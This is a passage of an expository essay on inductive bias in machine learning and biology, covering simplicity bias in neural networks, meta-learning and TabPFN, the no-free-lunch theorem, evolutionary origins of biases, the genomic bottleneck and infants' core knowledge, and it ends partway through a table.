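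Two studies from 2025 extended the test to more languages and reached less favourable conclusions. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and found that it usually learned each one better than its impossible versions. However, the real languages as a group did not separate cleanly from the impossible ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues used a wider range of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. GPT-2 seems to have some preference for local order, but it does not reliably favour the kinds of grammar that humans use.

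### Tasks that the usual bias does not suit

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which a different bias would work better. They changed the activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs before passing the result on. The usual choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Earlier work by Teney had found that much of the preference for simple functions comes from using the ReLU.

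The researchers learned alternative activation functions instead of designing them by hand. Each candidate consisted of about fifty points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the candidate fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the candidate to improve accuracy on held-out examples. Each round used new random weights so that the result would suit the task rather than one particular network. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

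On four standard image collections, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLUs. When the search started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth version that many networks already use. The researchers then had networks output the class of the same images as a number, such as 3.0 for a picture of a 3. The learned activation functions were clearly better on this task, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. Since the images had not changed, whether the bias is suitable must depend on the target as well as the inputs.

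They found the same on many of sixteen tabular datasets. Learned activation functions closed the usual performance gap with decision trees by producing sharp jumps at thresholds. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLUs did quite well on some of them.

A preference for simple functions can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. In one experiment, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and in training either was enough to determine the label. The standard network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A learned activation function could shift the network towards the photograph, but with enough training the network again relied mainly on the digit.

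The last group of tasks used arithmetic that wraps round, such as adding two numbers on a clock with 27 hours. ReLU networks often memorise the training examples of such a task long before they can solve new ones. Networks with a learned, wave-shaped activation function reached high accuracy on new examples about ten times sooner. A single activation function learned from 22 such tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

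Clock arithmetic has a very short program, so this result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for low Kolmogorov complexity. ReLU networks seem to prefer functions whose output changes little between nearby inputs. Such functions often have short descriptions, but so do some functions whose output changes constantly. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) mentions other measures of simplicity, including how close the boundary between classes is to a straight line, and proposes one based on frequencies. These measures may rank the same two functions differently.

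Any activation function tuned to a dataset has an advantage over one that isn't, so some improvement was to be expected. But the same tuning gained almost nothing on image classification, which suggests that the usual bias suits those tasks better. The networks were small and of the most basic type. Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias is effective on average, and suggest that researchers arrived at ReLUs by trial and error, largely on vision tasks.

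### Whether simplicity explains generalization

Wilson thinks the random-label experiment is not mysterious. In 2020, he and Pavel Izmailov reproduced it with Gaussian processes, a much older method. By his account, a learner will behave this way if it can represent almost any function, has to fit the data, and prefers the simplest function that fits. No simple function fits random labels, so the learner ends up with a complicated one, but a simple function fits real labels and also predicts new cases. Wilson describes the preference as one for low Kolmogorov complexity and regards combining it with flexibility as a recipe for general-purpose learners.

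Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may prefer simple functions. They object to inferring that these functions will predict new cases, because the classical theorems apply to simple hypothesis classes, not to simple individual functions. Even a class that looks simple may not qualify. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is infinite, so the theorems give no guarantee for them.

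Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that, for single functions, people now appeal to "simplicity" where they once relied on a theorem. The word makes a substantive assumption about which functions are likely to be right look like an ordinary use of Occam's razor.

The bound that Goldblum and colleagues used gives a single network a better guarantee if its description is shorter, because few functions can have short descriptions in any one language. A network of 2,000 bits belongs to a class of at most 2^2001 functions, and the bound is the guarantee for that class. It would hold equally well in a language that made grue-like functions short, but none of those functions would fit real data. The bound therefore explains why a compact network that fits its training data also does well on new data from the same source, but not why compact networks fit real data.

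Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that a preference within a very large class guarantees against overfitting only if it suits the problem. Mingard and colleagues' experiment illustrates this, since a strong bias helped on simple targets but was of little use on complex ones. Wilson's recipe therefore describes well how networks can succeed, provided that real targets are simple in the sense the network prefers. That condition itself needs explaining, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible explanations.

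### Simple laws, tidy data or local matches

The most ambitious explanation is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen (2025) proposes a "principle of nomic simplicity", which states that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nothing more basic can justify it, but argues that we have to adopt some fundamental principle to make sense of induction and that this is a good candidate. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a general assumption is hard to believe and of little use. They add that inferring a simple world from the success of machine learning reverses the explanation, since that success is what we wanted to explain.

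Even if Chen is right about laws, the function from a photograph to the word "dog" is not a law of nature. A world with simple laws can also contain unlearnable targets, such as encrypted messages. Inferring that targets are learnable from the simplicity of laws requires further premises about how the data arise, such as Lin and colleagues' premises about locality and stages.

Another possibility is that people make the data simple. Before a network sees a dataset, someone has decided what to record, how to classify it and which cases to leave out. The handwritten digits in the standard collection, for example, are all centred and of similar size. Sterkenburg and colleagues do not mean that people put the patterns in by hand, because an image network receives only colour values and has to find the patterns itself. They acknowledge that this explanation fits some data better than others, since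 people do very little to prepare the text that language models learn from. People also choose every column of a table, yet Teney and colleagues found that many tables do not suit the usual bias. Preparing data may therefore make them simple, but not necessarily in a way that suits a ReLU network's bias.

The most modest of the three explanations is that the match is local, so each field needs its own account of why a given bias works there. Batterman and Woodward's work on photographs is one such account. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this explanation a retreat because it gives up the hope of a single principle behind all successful learning. It has the best support of the three. When Teney and colleagues changed the task but kept the same images and type of network, the best bias changed too. But it explains matches only after someone has found them. Teney and colleagues say that predicting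 whether a network suits a dataset before training is an open problem.

A neural network designed for photographs still predicts airline delays much better than guessing does. A weak preference for simple functions may therefore help in most fields, even if nearly every field has some other bias that works better.

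## Learning a bias from many tasks

A learner that meets many tasks from one field can use them to find a bias that suits the field. Researchers call this meta-learning. Teney and colleagues did it on a small scale when they fitted an activation function to 22 clock-arithmetic tasks. At the lower level of meta-learning, the learner uses examples to find the target function of a single task, while at the upper level it uses whole tasks to find a bias that will help with the next one.

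### Bags of marbles

Statisticians call the Bayesian version of this a hierarchical model. Suppose each task is a large bag of marbles, each black or white, and the learner has to predict the colour of the next marble it draws. Some bags are uniform, either all black or all white with equal probability. The rest are mixed, and a coin toss decided the colour of each marble in them. The learner doesn't know the share s of bags that are uniform, and at first it treats every value of s between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

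The learner now empties n bags, and all of them turn out to be uniform. By Bayes' rule, each value of s gets a weight proportional to s^n, and the probability that the next bag is uniform is the weighted average of s:

∫ s^(n+1) ds / ∫ s^n ds = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

If the first marble from the next bag is white, the probability that the bag is uniform does not change, because uniform and mixed bags are equally likely to produce a white first marble. The second marble is certain to be white if the bag is uniform and has a 50% chance of being white if the bag is mixed.

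| Uniform bags emptied so far | Chance that the next bag is uniform | Chance that its second marble matches its first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |

The learner has learned that one marble is a good guide to the rest of its bag. It has not come to expect white marbles, since it would be just as confident about black after drawing a black one. A bag counts as only one observation about s, however many marbles it holds, so emptying a single bag of a million marbles gives 83%, and reaching 99.5% takes a hundred bags.

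### Baxter's bound

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) proved that a learner can learn a bias without assuming a prior. In his model, a task is a probability distribution over labelled examples, and an environment is a probability distribution Q over tasks. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes. It sees m examples from each of n tasks drawn from Q, and might then pick the class whose members fit those tasks best on average. A class is good if it contains an accurate hypothesis for most tasks from Q, including new ones.

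Baxter applied this to a neural network whose first layers turn each input into k features. All tasks share these layers, which have W weights, and each task has about k weights of its own for combining the features. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of examples that suffices for each task grows in proportion to

k + W/n.

The network has to learn each task's own weights from that task's examples, but it can learn the shared weights from the examples of all n tasks together. Suppose each task has k = 10 weights of its own and the tasks share W = 10,000. Ignoring constants, a single task then requires about 10,010 examples, a hundred tasks require 110 each, and 10,000 tasks require 11 each. Once the network has learned the shared layers, the number of examples required for a new task is proportional to k alone.

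The learner also needs a number of tasks roughly proportional to W to be confident that the features will work on new tasks and not only on those it has seen. The constants in the general theorem are so large that an error margin of 0.1 with 99% confidence requires more than 170,000 tasks, even for the smallest possible family. Far fewer tasks can be enough in practice. Baxter and Peter Bartlett fitted a measure of distance between images to 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

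The guarantee covers the average over new tasks, so the learned class can still fail on some of them. If the error of its best hypothesis for each task averages 5%, that error can reach 20% on at most a quarter of tasks.

The family of classes is also an assumption, which Baxter calls the learner's "hyper-bias". More tasks will not help if no class in the family suits the environment, and there is no bias to learn if the only class is the set of all functions. Baxter argues that a family is often much easier to choose than a class, because it can be enough to assume that a small set of useful features exists and then learn those features from the tasks.

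### Copying a prior into a network

People can choose which bias a network learns by choosing its environment. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One example is the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They used a Bayesian prior over rules built from a few basic operations, with more probability on rules that use fewer operations, and drew thousands of languages from it as training tasks.

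For each language, they made a copy of the network, trained it on some strings and measured its errors on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, a network with these starting weights should need only a few examples to learn any language that is probable under the prior.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages left out of this training. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner designed for the purpose, whereas the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. It was also fast enough to train on 8.5 million words that parents spoke to their children, and it learned some aspects of English, such as recursion, better than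 a standard network did.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a prior. A prior keeps counting against improbable hypotheses throughout learning, but starting weights affect only where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for about 55 passes, it increasingly overfitted, most clearly on languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

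They also object that the original score covered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, the network had a perfect score by the original measure. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 As, and training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner found the rule itself, which works for any length.

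The criticism seems right about the word "prior", but the network did learn a useful bias. It handled strings more than twice as long as any in its training set. In this language, only about one string in five million has more than 38 As. The meta-training rewarded good predictions on likely strings, and very long ones almost never occurred.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used meta-learning in 2023 to teach a network to combine instructions. They trained it on many small invented languages, in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. On new languages it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. Well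 and colleagues cite this work too as a case in which meta-learning did not extend to longer sequences.

### Tables from random causal models

Decision trees usually outperform deep networks on tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reversed this for small tables in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained their network, a transformer called TabPFN, entirely on invented tables, about 130 million of them according to *TabClustPFN* (2026).

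A random causal model generates each table. It is a network of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others through a random function, plus noise. One column serves as the label. TabPFN receives some complete rows and must predict the missing label in another. Across tables drawn from a prior, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian one,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) · p(π | D) dπ,

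where D is the set of complete rows, x is the incomplete row, y is its label and π is a possible source of the table. Training the network to reduce its log loss therefore moves it towards Bayesian prediction, without anyone having to compute the integral. When TabPFN is given a real table, its weights stay fixed. It takes the complete rows as input and produces its predictions directly.

Hollmann and colleagues report that TabPFN did better on classification in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Slides from Prior Labs (2025), which develops TabPFN, list the model's limits as 10,000 rows, 500 features and ten classes. Google later trained a similar network, TabFM, on synthetic data. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* claims that this network consistently beats heavily tuned standard methods.

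TabPFN was trained on invented tables that contained no facts about patients, borrowers or flights, so its success on real tables must come from more general patterns that tables from different fields share. *TabStruct* (2025) concludes that random causal models reflect the structure of a substantial proportion of real tables. This is good evidence that real tables share some structure, but weaker evidence that the structure is causal. The designers also gave the invented tables other features of real ones, such as uneven noise and a mix of numbers and categories, so beating decision trees does not show which features mattered.

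### Abstract data before text

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a much wider environment of sequences generated by random programs. They trained networks on these sequences to approximate Solomonoff induction. Larger networks approximated it more closely, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

More recent work uses simple generated data to prepare language models for ordinary training. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on tasks such as sorting symbols, removing duplicates or continuing a string of balanced brackets. In a memory test, a small model received thirty pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of one of them. Training on brackets beforehand raised its accuracy from about 10% to 98%.

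They then trained larger models on text, computer code and written mathematics. Models trained first on a small amount of generated data needed only 55% of the text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it. For text, the generated data amounted to about 0.3% of the usual training data. The structure of the generated data was essential. In the small-model tests, the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the symbols in each sequence or the trained weights within each layer.

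One explanation for such gains is that brackets teach a model something about grammar, since both brackets and phrases can be nested. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this on models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. In most comparisons, starting with brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by about one point. With 3 billion weights and one mixture of training data, it saved at least 21 billion of 84 billion tokens. Starting with the same amount of ordinary text made almost no difference.

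Along with these gains, the models became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text in all twelve combinations of model size and training data. In only one combination did they show a stable improvement in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the matching opening bracket, so Yamaguchi and colleagues think that the models learn to retrieve particular items from far back. Another task, in which each row of cells depends on the row before, also requires this kind of retrieval and helped about as much, although it has no grammar.

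Training on the task of removing duplicates lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this task requires a model only to record which symbols have occurred, not where. Jiang and colleagues, however, found it to be one of their three most useful tasks. The amount of training may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens of generated data and found that more was not always better, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion.

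The two groups also report different results for code. Jiang and colleagues found clear savings, but when Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a model only on code and mathematics, the benefit fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Yamaguchi's group measured the benefit with benchmarks that mostly test language and general knowledge, whereas Jiang's group measured loss on code itself.

The transfer shows that invented and real tasks share some structure, but that structure may be as simple as needing to look back for a particular item. People also chose the generators with real data in mind and kept the ones that worked, so part of the success comes from what they already knew about the world.

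### The no-free-lunch theorem for sequences of tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner that starts with no bias cannot acquire one from experience. They apply the no-free-lunch counting argument to whole tasks. Suppose there are N tasks, each a function with n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the first m functions in full. Then k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions fit what it has seen. Each of the k^n possible functions comes next in the same number of these sequences, k^((N−m−1)n).

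To prove this, we can view a sequence of N tasks as a single function that maps each task's number to that task's whole function. This single function has N inputs and k^n possible outputs, so the original count applies. Therefore, if all sequences are equally likely, past tasks carry no information about the next one, even though the learner knows them completely.

In the marble example, suppose each bag holds three numbered marbles, so there are eight ways to fill it. If all sequences of 101 bags are equally likely, then after 100 uniform bags, all eight fillings of the last bag are still equally likely. The chance that it is uniform is one in four, and if its first marble is white, the chance that the second is white is still 50%. The earlier learner reached 99.5% because it treated all values of s, rather than all sequences, as equally likely. Before seeing any bags, it gave a run of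 100 uniform bags a probability of 1 in 101. If all sequences are equally likely, that probability is less than 1 in 10^60.

Baxter's theorem is compatible with this result. It holds for every environment, including one that draws each task uniformly from all functions. But in that environment, a learner with enough data would almost certainly find only that every small class fits badly. To learn a useful bias, the learner therefore needs a fixed environment whose tasks have something in common, and a family of classes or an upper-level prior that allows it to discover what they share.

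An assumption about the environment can be much vaguer than an assumption about a single task. Suppose another learner starts with a prior on s proportional to (1 − s)^8, which has an average of 10% and so makes uniform bags unlikely. After 100 uniform bags, it gives the next one a 92% chance of being uniform, close to the first learner's 99%. Baxter is therefore right that the upper level is often easier to get right, though a learner still needs some uneven bias at the outset, as Ebtekar and colleagues show. Natural selection may have supplied that bias in people and other animals, but Ebtekar and colleagues' result applies to natural selection too.

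### Tasks from outside the environment

A learned bias can do harm when the next task comes from a different source. Suppose the learner that has emptied 100 uniform bags gets a mixed bag from another factory and draws a white marble, then a black one. It had given black a probability of 0.5%, so its log loss on the second marble is 7.7 bits. A learner with no experience of bags would have given black a probability of 25%, for a loss of 2 bits. The experienced learner recovers at once, because the black marble proves that the bag is mixed.

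Networks like TabPFN face the same problem when the process behind a table changes over time, for example when a bank's new customers differ from its old ones. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes a version trained on tables from causal models that change over time. *TabPFN* and its relatives also learn only to predict. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that they are not designed to estimate the effect of a medical treatment and proposes training networks to do so. In both cases, researchers noticed what the training environment lacked and added it by hand.

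A wider environment makes such surprises rarer but weakens the bias. Baxter notes that the best class for an environment is the smallest one that contains good hypotheses for all its tasks, because a larger class takes more examples to search. Random programs cover almost every pattern a learner might meet, but training on them biases a network less strongly toward the particular patterns found in tables or text.

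## Evolution as a source of biases

Animals have biases that no individual learned, and natural selection is the obvious explanation of why those biases work. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known version of this explanation. He asked why our inborn sense of which things are similar fits nature well enough for our predictions to succeed so often. He answered that creatures whose predictions are persistently wrong tend to die before they reproduce. If offspring inherit some of their parents' standards of similarity, the standards that lead to better predictions will spread.

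### Quine's circle

The usual objection is that this argument assumes the induction it is meant to justify. Selection can explain why our standards of similarity worked for our ancestors, but concluding that they will keep working is itself an induction, which is the circularity Hume described. The theory of evolution also rests on inductions from fossils, breeding and other evidence.

Quine accepted the circularity of using science, which relies on induction, to explain induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he regarded the theory of knowledge as part of science and did not try to justify science by anything firmer. He set aside the question of why nature has regularities and asked only why humans have expectations that match them, which a biologist can reasonably explain by natural selection.

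But selection cannot fully explain our inductive biases. Suppose some of our ancestors had sorted things into "grue" and "bleen", with a switch date that is still in the future. They would have made the same predictions as everyone else so far and left just as many descendants, so selection could not have removed them. If no such people exist, they must have arisen rarely or never.

### Selection in a population of functions

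Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with a toy model. Each creature's genes make it compute one function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day the environment presents a number x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. The population is infinite, so every function is present from the start and the model needs no mutations.

Suppose every function is equally common at the start, and the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 6,859 survives all three days. On the fourth day the number is 0, and one survivor in nineteen gets it right, the same proportion as on the first day. Selection has changed the population as Bayes' rule updates a uniform prior, so the survivors are no better than the original population at getting a new number right.

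A tiny unevenness in the starting mix of creatures changes the outcome. Suppose one creature in a million computes f(x) = x and the others are an even mixture, as before. The table shows what happens if there is a new number each day.

| Days survived | Share of survivors that compute f(x) = x | Share that will survive the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 12% | 16% |
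| 5 | 71% | 73% |
| 6 | 98% | 98% |

After six days, nearly all the survivors answer correctly on numbers that none of them has met. But if another one in a million creatures had returned x for every number x except 18, they would have remained as common as the correct ones until 18 came up.

Selection can therefore amplify a good bias, but something else has to make that bias more common than the alternatives. Ebtekar and colleagues think chemistry does this, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices. Functions that a simple circuit can compute would then arise more often than others, even near the beginning of life.

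### Why simple forms arise more often

The shapes of molecules provide good evidence of such unevenness. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, studied which forms random mutations produce. Mutations change the genome, and development or chemistry turns the genome into a form. A symmetric form usually needs fewer instructions because its parts repeat, so more of the genome can vary without affecting it. If one form requires ten bits of the genome to have particular values and another requires thirty, random genomes will produce the first about a million times as often.

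Johnston and colleagues compare this to typing computer programs at random, which favours outputs that have a short program. They expect the probability of a form p to obey

P(p) ≤ 2^(−a·K(p) − b),

where K(p) is an estimate of the form's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on how genomes produce forms. Mingard and colleagues found a similar relation when they drew the weights of neural networks at random.

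To separate variation from selection, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. Shapes made of sixteen tiles had the highest fitness, and all 13,079,255 of them were equally fit. Only seventeen of these look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Picking sixteen-tile shapes at random with equal probability would produce one of the seventeen about once in 770,000 tries. Selection explains why the winning shapes had sixteen tiles, but not why so many were symmetric, because symmetry gave them no advantage.

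Real molecules show a similar pattern. Symmetric arrangements make up a much larger share of six-part protein complexes than of all possible six-part arrangements. RNA molecules of thirty units can fold in about three million ways, but only 17,603 of these appeared in a database of natural RNA. Folds that random sequences produced more often also tended to appear more often in the database (correlation 0.71). Johnston and colleagues also varied the 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle. The cycle found in nature was both the simplest and the most common of all those the model produced.

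A symmetric protein might also work better than an irregular one, so the natural cases are less clear than the simulation. The RNA result is harder to explain by selection, since random sequences have not undergone any. Johnston and colleagues accept that their argument may not hold for traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same preference for simple forms in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures used as a simplified model of how bodies develop, but notes that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. None of this work measured behaviour or learning, so extending the result to biases in the brain is speculative but reasonable.

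Johnston and colleagues add that a strong bias in variation can outweigh differences in fitness. A simple form may spread because it arises early and often, while a fitter but more complicated one never appears. An animal's preference for simple patterns could have evolved in the same way, in which case it would not be evidence that simple patterns were common in its surroundings.

### A genome too small for the brain

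The human genome is too small to list all the brain's connections, which is another reason to expect general rules in the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares the genome's capacity with the information such a list would need. The genome has about three billion units, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most six billion bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with more than a thousand connections. Specifying the target of each connection takes 37 bits, so the full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

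The genome of a small worm with 302 neurons has ample room to list every connection between them. For larger brains, the genome can only encode wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" or "repeat this module". Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Such rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit a framework and fill it in by learning. When young rats first explore the space outside the nest, their brains form a map of it straight away, but they have to learn what the map contains.

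Zador suggests that the bottleneck prevents a kind of overfitting. A genome with little space would keep wiring rules that are useful in many situations and lose the details of particular ones. He also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours, so our ancestors could have evolved a larger one, and the small size may be an advantage. This is weak support, because the bottleneck would exist at any genome size known in animals. Even the lungfish's genome could hold less than one part in 10,000 of the list for a human brain.

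### Testing the bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, modelled the genome as a small neural network that generates all the weights of a larger one. Given the labels of two units in the larger network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its weights, used the small one to generate the large network again, and repeated the cycle many times.

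For handwritten digits, a genome of 1,973 numbers generated a network with 636,010 weights and other parameters. Without further training, this network classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. A network generated from a genome of 613 numbers still classified 79% correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller than itself classified 76% correctly, compared with 89% after full training.

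These scores show that a small genome can store the solution to a task already learned. A useful bias should also help with new tasks, and the results there were mixed. Starting from the genome for digits made learning to classify pictures of clothes slightly slower than starting from random weights. Starting from the genome for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about twenty passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well, but the genome contained 92 times fewer numbers.

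Compression had a clearer advantage when Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer of the network. The network reached 50% accuracy on house numbers after 3.2 passes when the genome generated that layer, compared with 4.8 when they copied it directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The first layers seem to have captured features that many kinds of pictures share, while the last layers were specific to the original categories.

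They also trained networks to control a simulated cheetah. The uncompressed networks often learned to move it by tumbling or sliding on its back, but the compressed networks learned to run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first and then adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones, which had to unlearn their old ways of moving.

On the original photographs, however, compression only raised the network's starting accuracy. From any given level of accuracy, the compressed network improved no faster than an ordinary one. The method also writes what each generation learned back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Natural selection passes much less information to the genome, because it depends only on which animals survive and reproduce.

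Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, tried the method on memory tasks, such as reporting whether the number of 1s among the last n digits is odd. They raised n step by step, adding a module to the network each time. The number of trained weights grew in proportion to n with ordinary training, but stayed almost constant when a genome generated the connections between modules. Networks with small modules also tolerated random changes to those connections better if a genome had generated them. They did not test whether the genome helped on a new task, so their results support the claim about compression but don't show that the bias is generally useful.

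### Fitness and truth

An inherited bias can help an animal survive without representing the world correctly. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, the mathematician Chetan Prakash and others argue that this is normal. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon lets us open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. *Objects of consciousness* argues that, in the same way, something in the world makes us see a lion but almost certainly does not resemble one.

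A small example shows how misleading perception could evolve. Suppose a creature has to choose between two territories, each with a water level of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. Levels 2 and 3 are worth ten units of fitness, while drought (level 1) and flood (level 4) are worth nothing. The creature can have only two perceptions. If it perceives levels 1 and 2 as "low" and levels 3 and 4 as "high", it averages five units whichever territory it chooses. If it perceives 2 and 3 as "good" and 1 and 4 as "bad", it can pick a good territory whenever there is one, and it averages 7.5 units. Selection therefore favours the second way of perceiving, although a creature that perceives this way cannot tell a drought from a flood.

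*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* proves a general theorem of this kind. A strategy that maximises expected fitness does consistently better than one that estimates the true state of the world, and its advantage depends on how many perceptions are possible. Much of this follows from ordinary decision theory, since the best prediction depends on how bad each mistake would be, as in the oatmeal example. But to choose well, a creature's behaviour must also reflect how probable each outcome really is, so maximising fitness still depends on facts about the world.

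A critic quoted in Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, objects that the simulations behind this work compare accurate perception of payoffs with accurate perception of resources, not truth with fitness. The games are designed to make payoffs and resources differ. The objection applies to the water example, where "good" correctly describes the territories that can support the creature.

*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that fitness rarely preserves the structure of the world. It proves that, as the number of possible states grows, the share of payoff functions that preserve structures such as order shrinks to zero. For example, ten different payoffs can be assigned to ten water levels in about 3.6 million ways, and in only one of them does the payoff rise steadily with the level. This argument counts all payoff functions equally,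 as the no-free-lunch theorems count all targets, and it has the same weakness, because real payoffs are not assigned at random. A slightly wetter territory is usually slightly better or slightly worse, so an animal benefits from perceiving which levels are close together, even if more water is not always better.

Most animals also use the same senses for many purposes, which can make perception more accurate. *Objects of consciousness* itself quotes a critic's remark that truth serves fitness when a tiger is charging at you. In the water example, suppose the creature also escapes predators by swimming, which is possible only at levels 3 and 4. To drink safely it must tell levels 2 and 3 from 1 and 4, and to escape it must tell 3 and 4 from 1 and 2. Perceptions that serve both purposes must distinguish all four levels, because each level has a different combination of uses.

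A creature could instead evolve a separate perception for each purpose, but this would probably need more wiring rules, and the genome has little room for them. Using perception for many purposes therefore favours perceiving real differences in the world. Perception still need not resemble the world in every respect, because a creature could tell the four levels apart by seeing them as four unrelated colours. Nor does this pressure apply to differences that never affected survival.

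### Beyond the niche

An evolved bias is evidence about the conditions in which it evolved. If mistakes reduced survival or reproduction and the same problem came up over many generations, the bias probably gave useful answers to that problem. In the toy model, this evidence covers only the numbers that came up, which did not include 18. If genomes rarely produce functions with a special exception at 18, most survivors will treat 18 like the other numbers, but whether they are right to do so depends on the environment.

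People have made accurate predictions about planets and atoms, which no ancestor needed to predict to survive. The success of these predictions is good evidence that some regularities extend far beyond our ancestors' surroundings, but scientists often had to abandon inherited expectations to make them. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes how our sense of similarity changes as we mature and eventually gives way to standards based on scientific theory. A whale looks like a fish, for example, but its lungs and milk are a better guide to the rest of its anatomy. Our inherited biases must have been weak enough for experience to correct them.

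Similar biases in species that live very differently would be better evidence of a general regularity. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that neurons in the early stages of vision respond to similar features in different species, while later stages are more specialised. We would expect this if simple local features are useful to almost any animal that sees. But related species may also have inherited these neurons from a common ancestor, and the similarity is not evidence about problems unrelated to vision.

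## Core knowledge as a candidate universal prior

The most specific proposal for a generally good inductive bias comes from research on infants. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that people are born with core knowledge, a small set of systems for representing objects, places, numbers, and the people and animals around them. Many other species seem to have the same systems, so the assumptions behind them may have worked in many habitats.

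### Six systems

*Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) describes four systems, for objects, agents, number and places, and suggests a fifth for social partners. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) summarises Spelke's 2022 book, which revises the fifth system and adds a sixth. The table gives the main assumptions and some limits of each system.

| System | Assumptions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
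| Objects | They hold together (cohesion), move on connected paths (continuity) and affect each other only by touching (contact) | Tracks about three at a time, and does not cover sand or liquids |
| Places | A place has a distance and direction from the surfaces around it | Ignores the colour and smell of those surfaces |
| Number | Sets have approximate sizes, which one can compare, add and subtract | Newborns distinguish 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
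| Agents | They act to reach goals, and do so efficiently | Newborns attend equally to the movements of a person and a hen |
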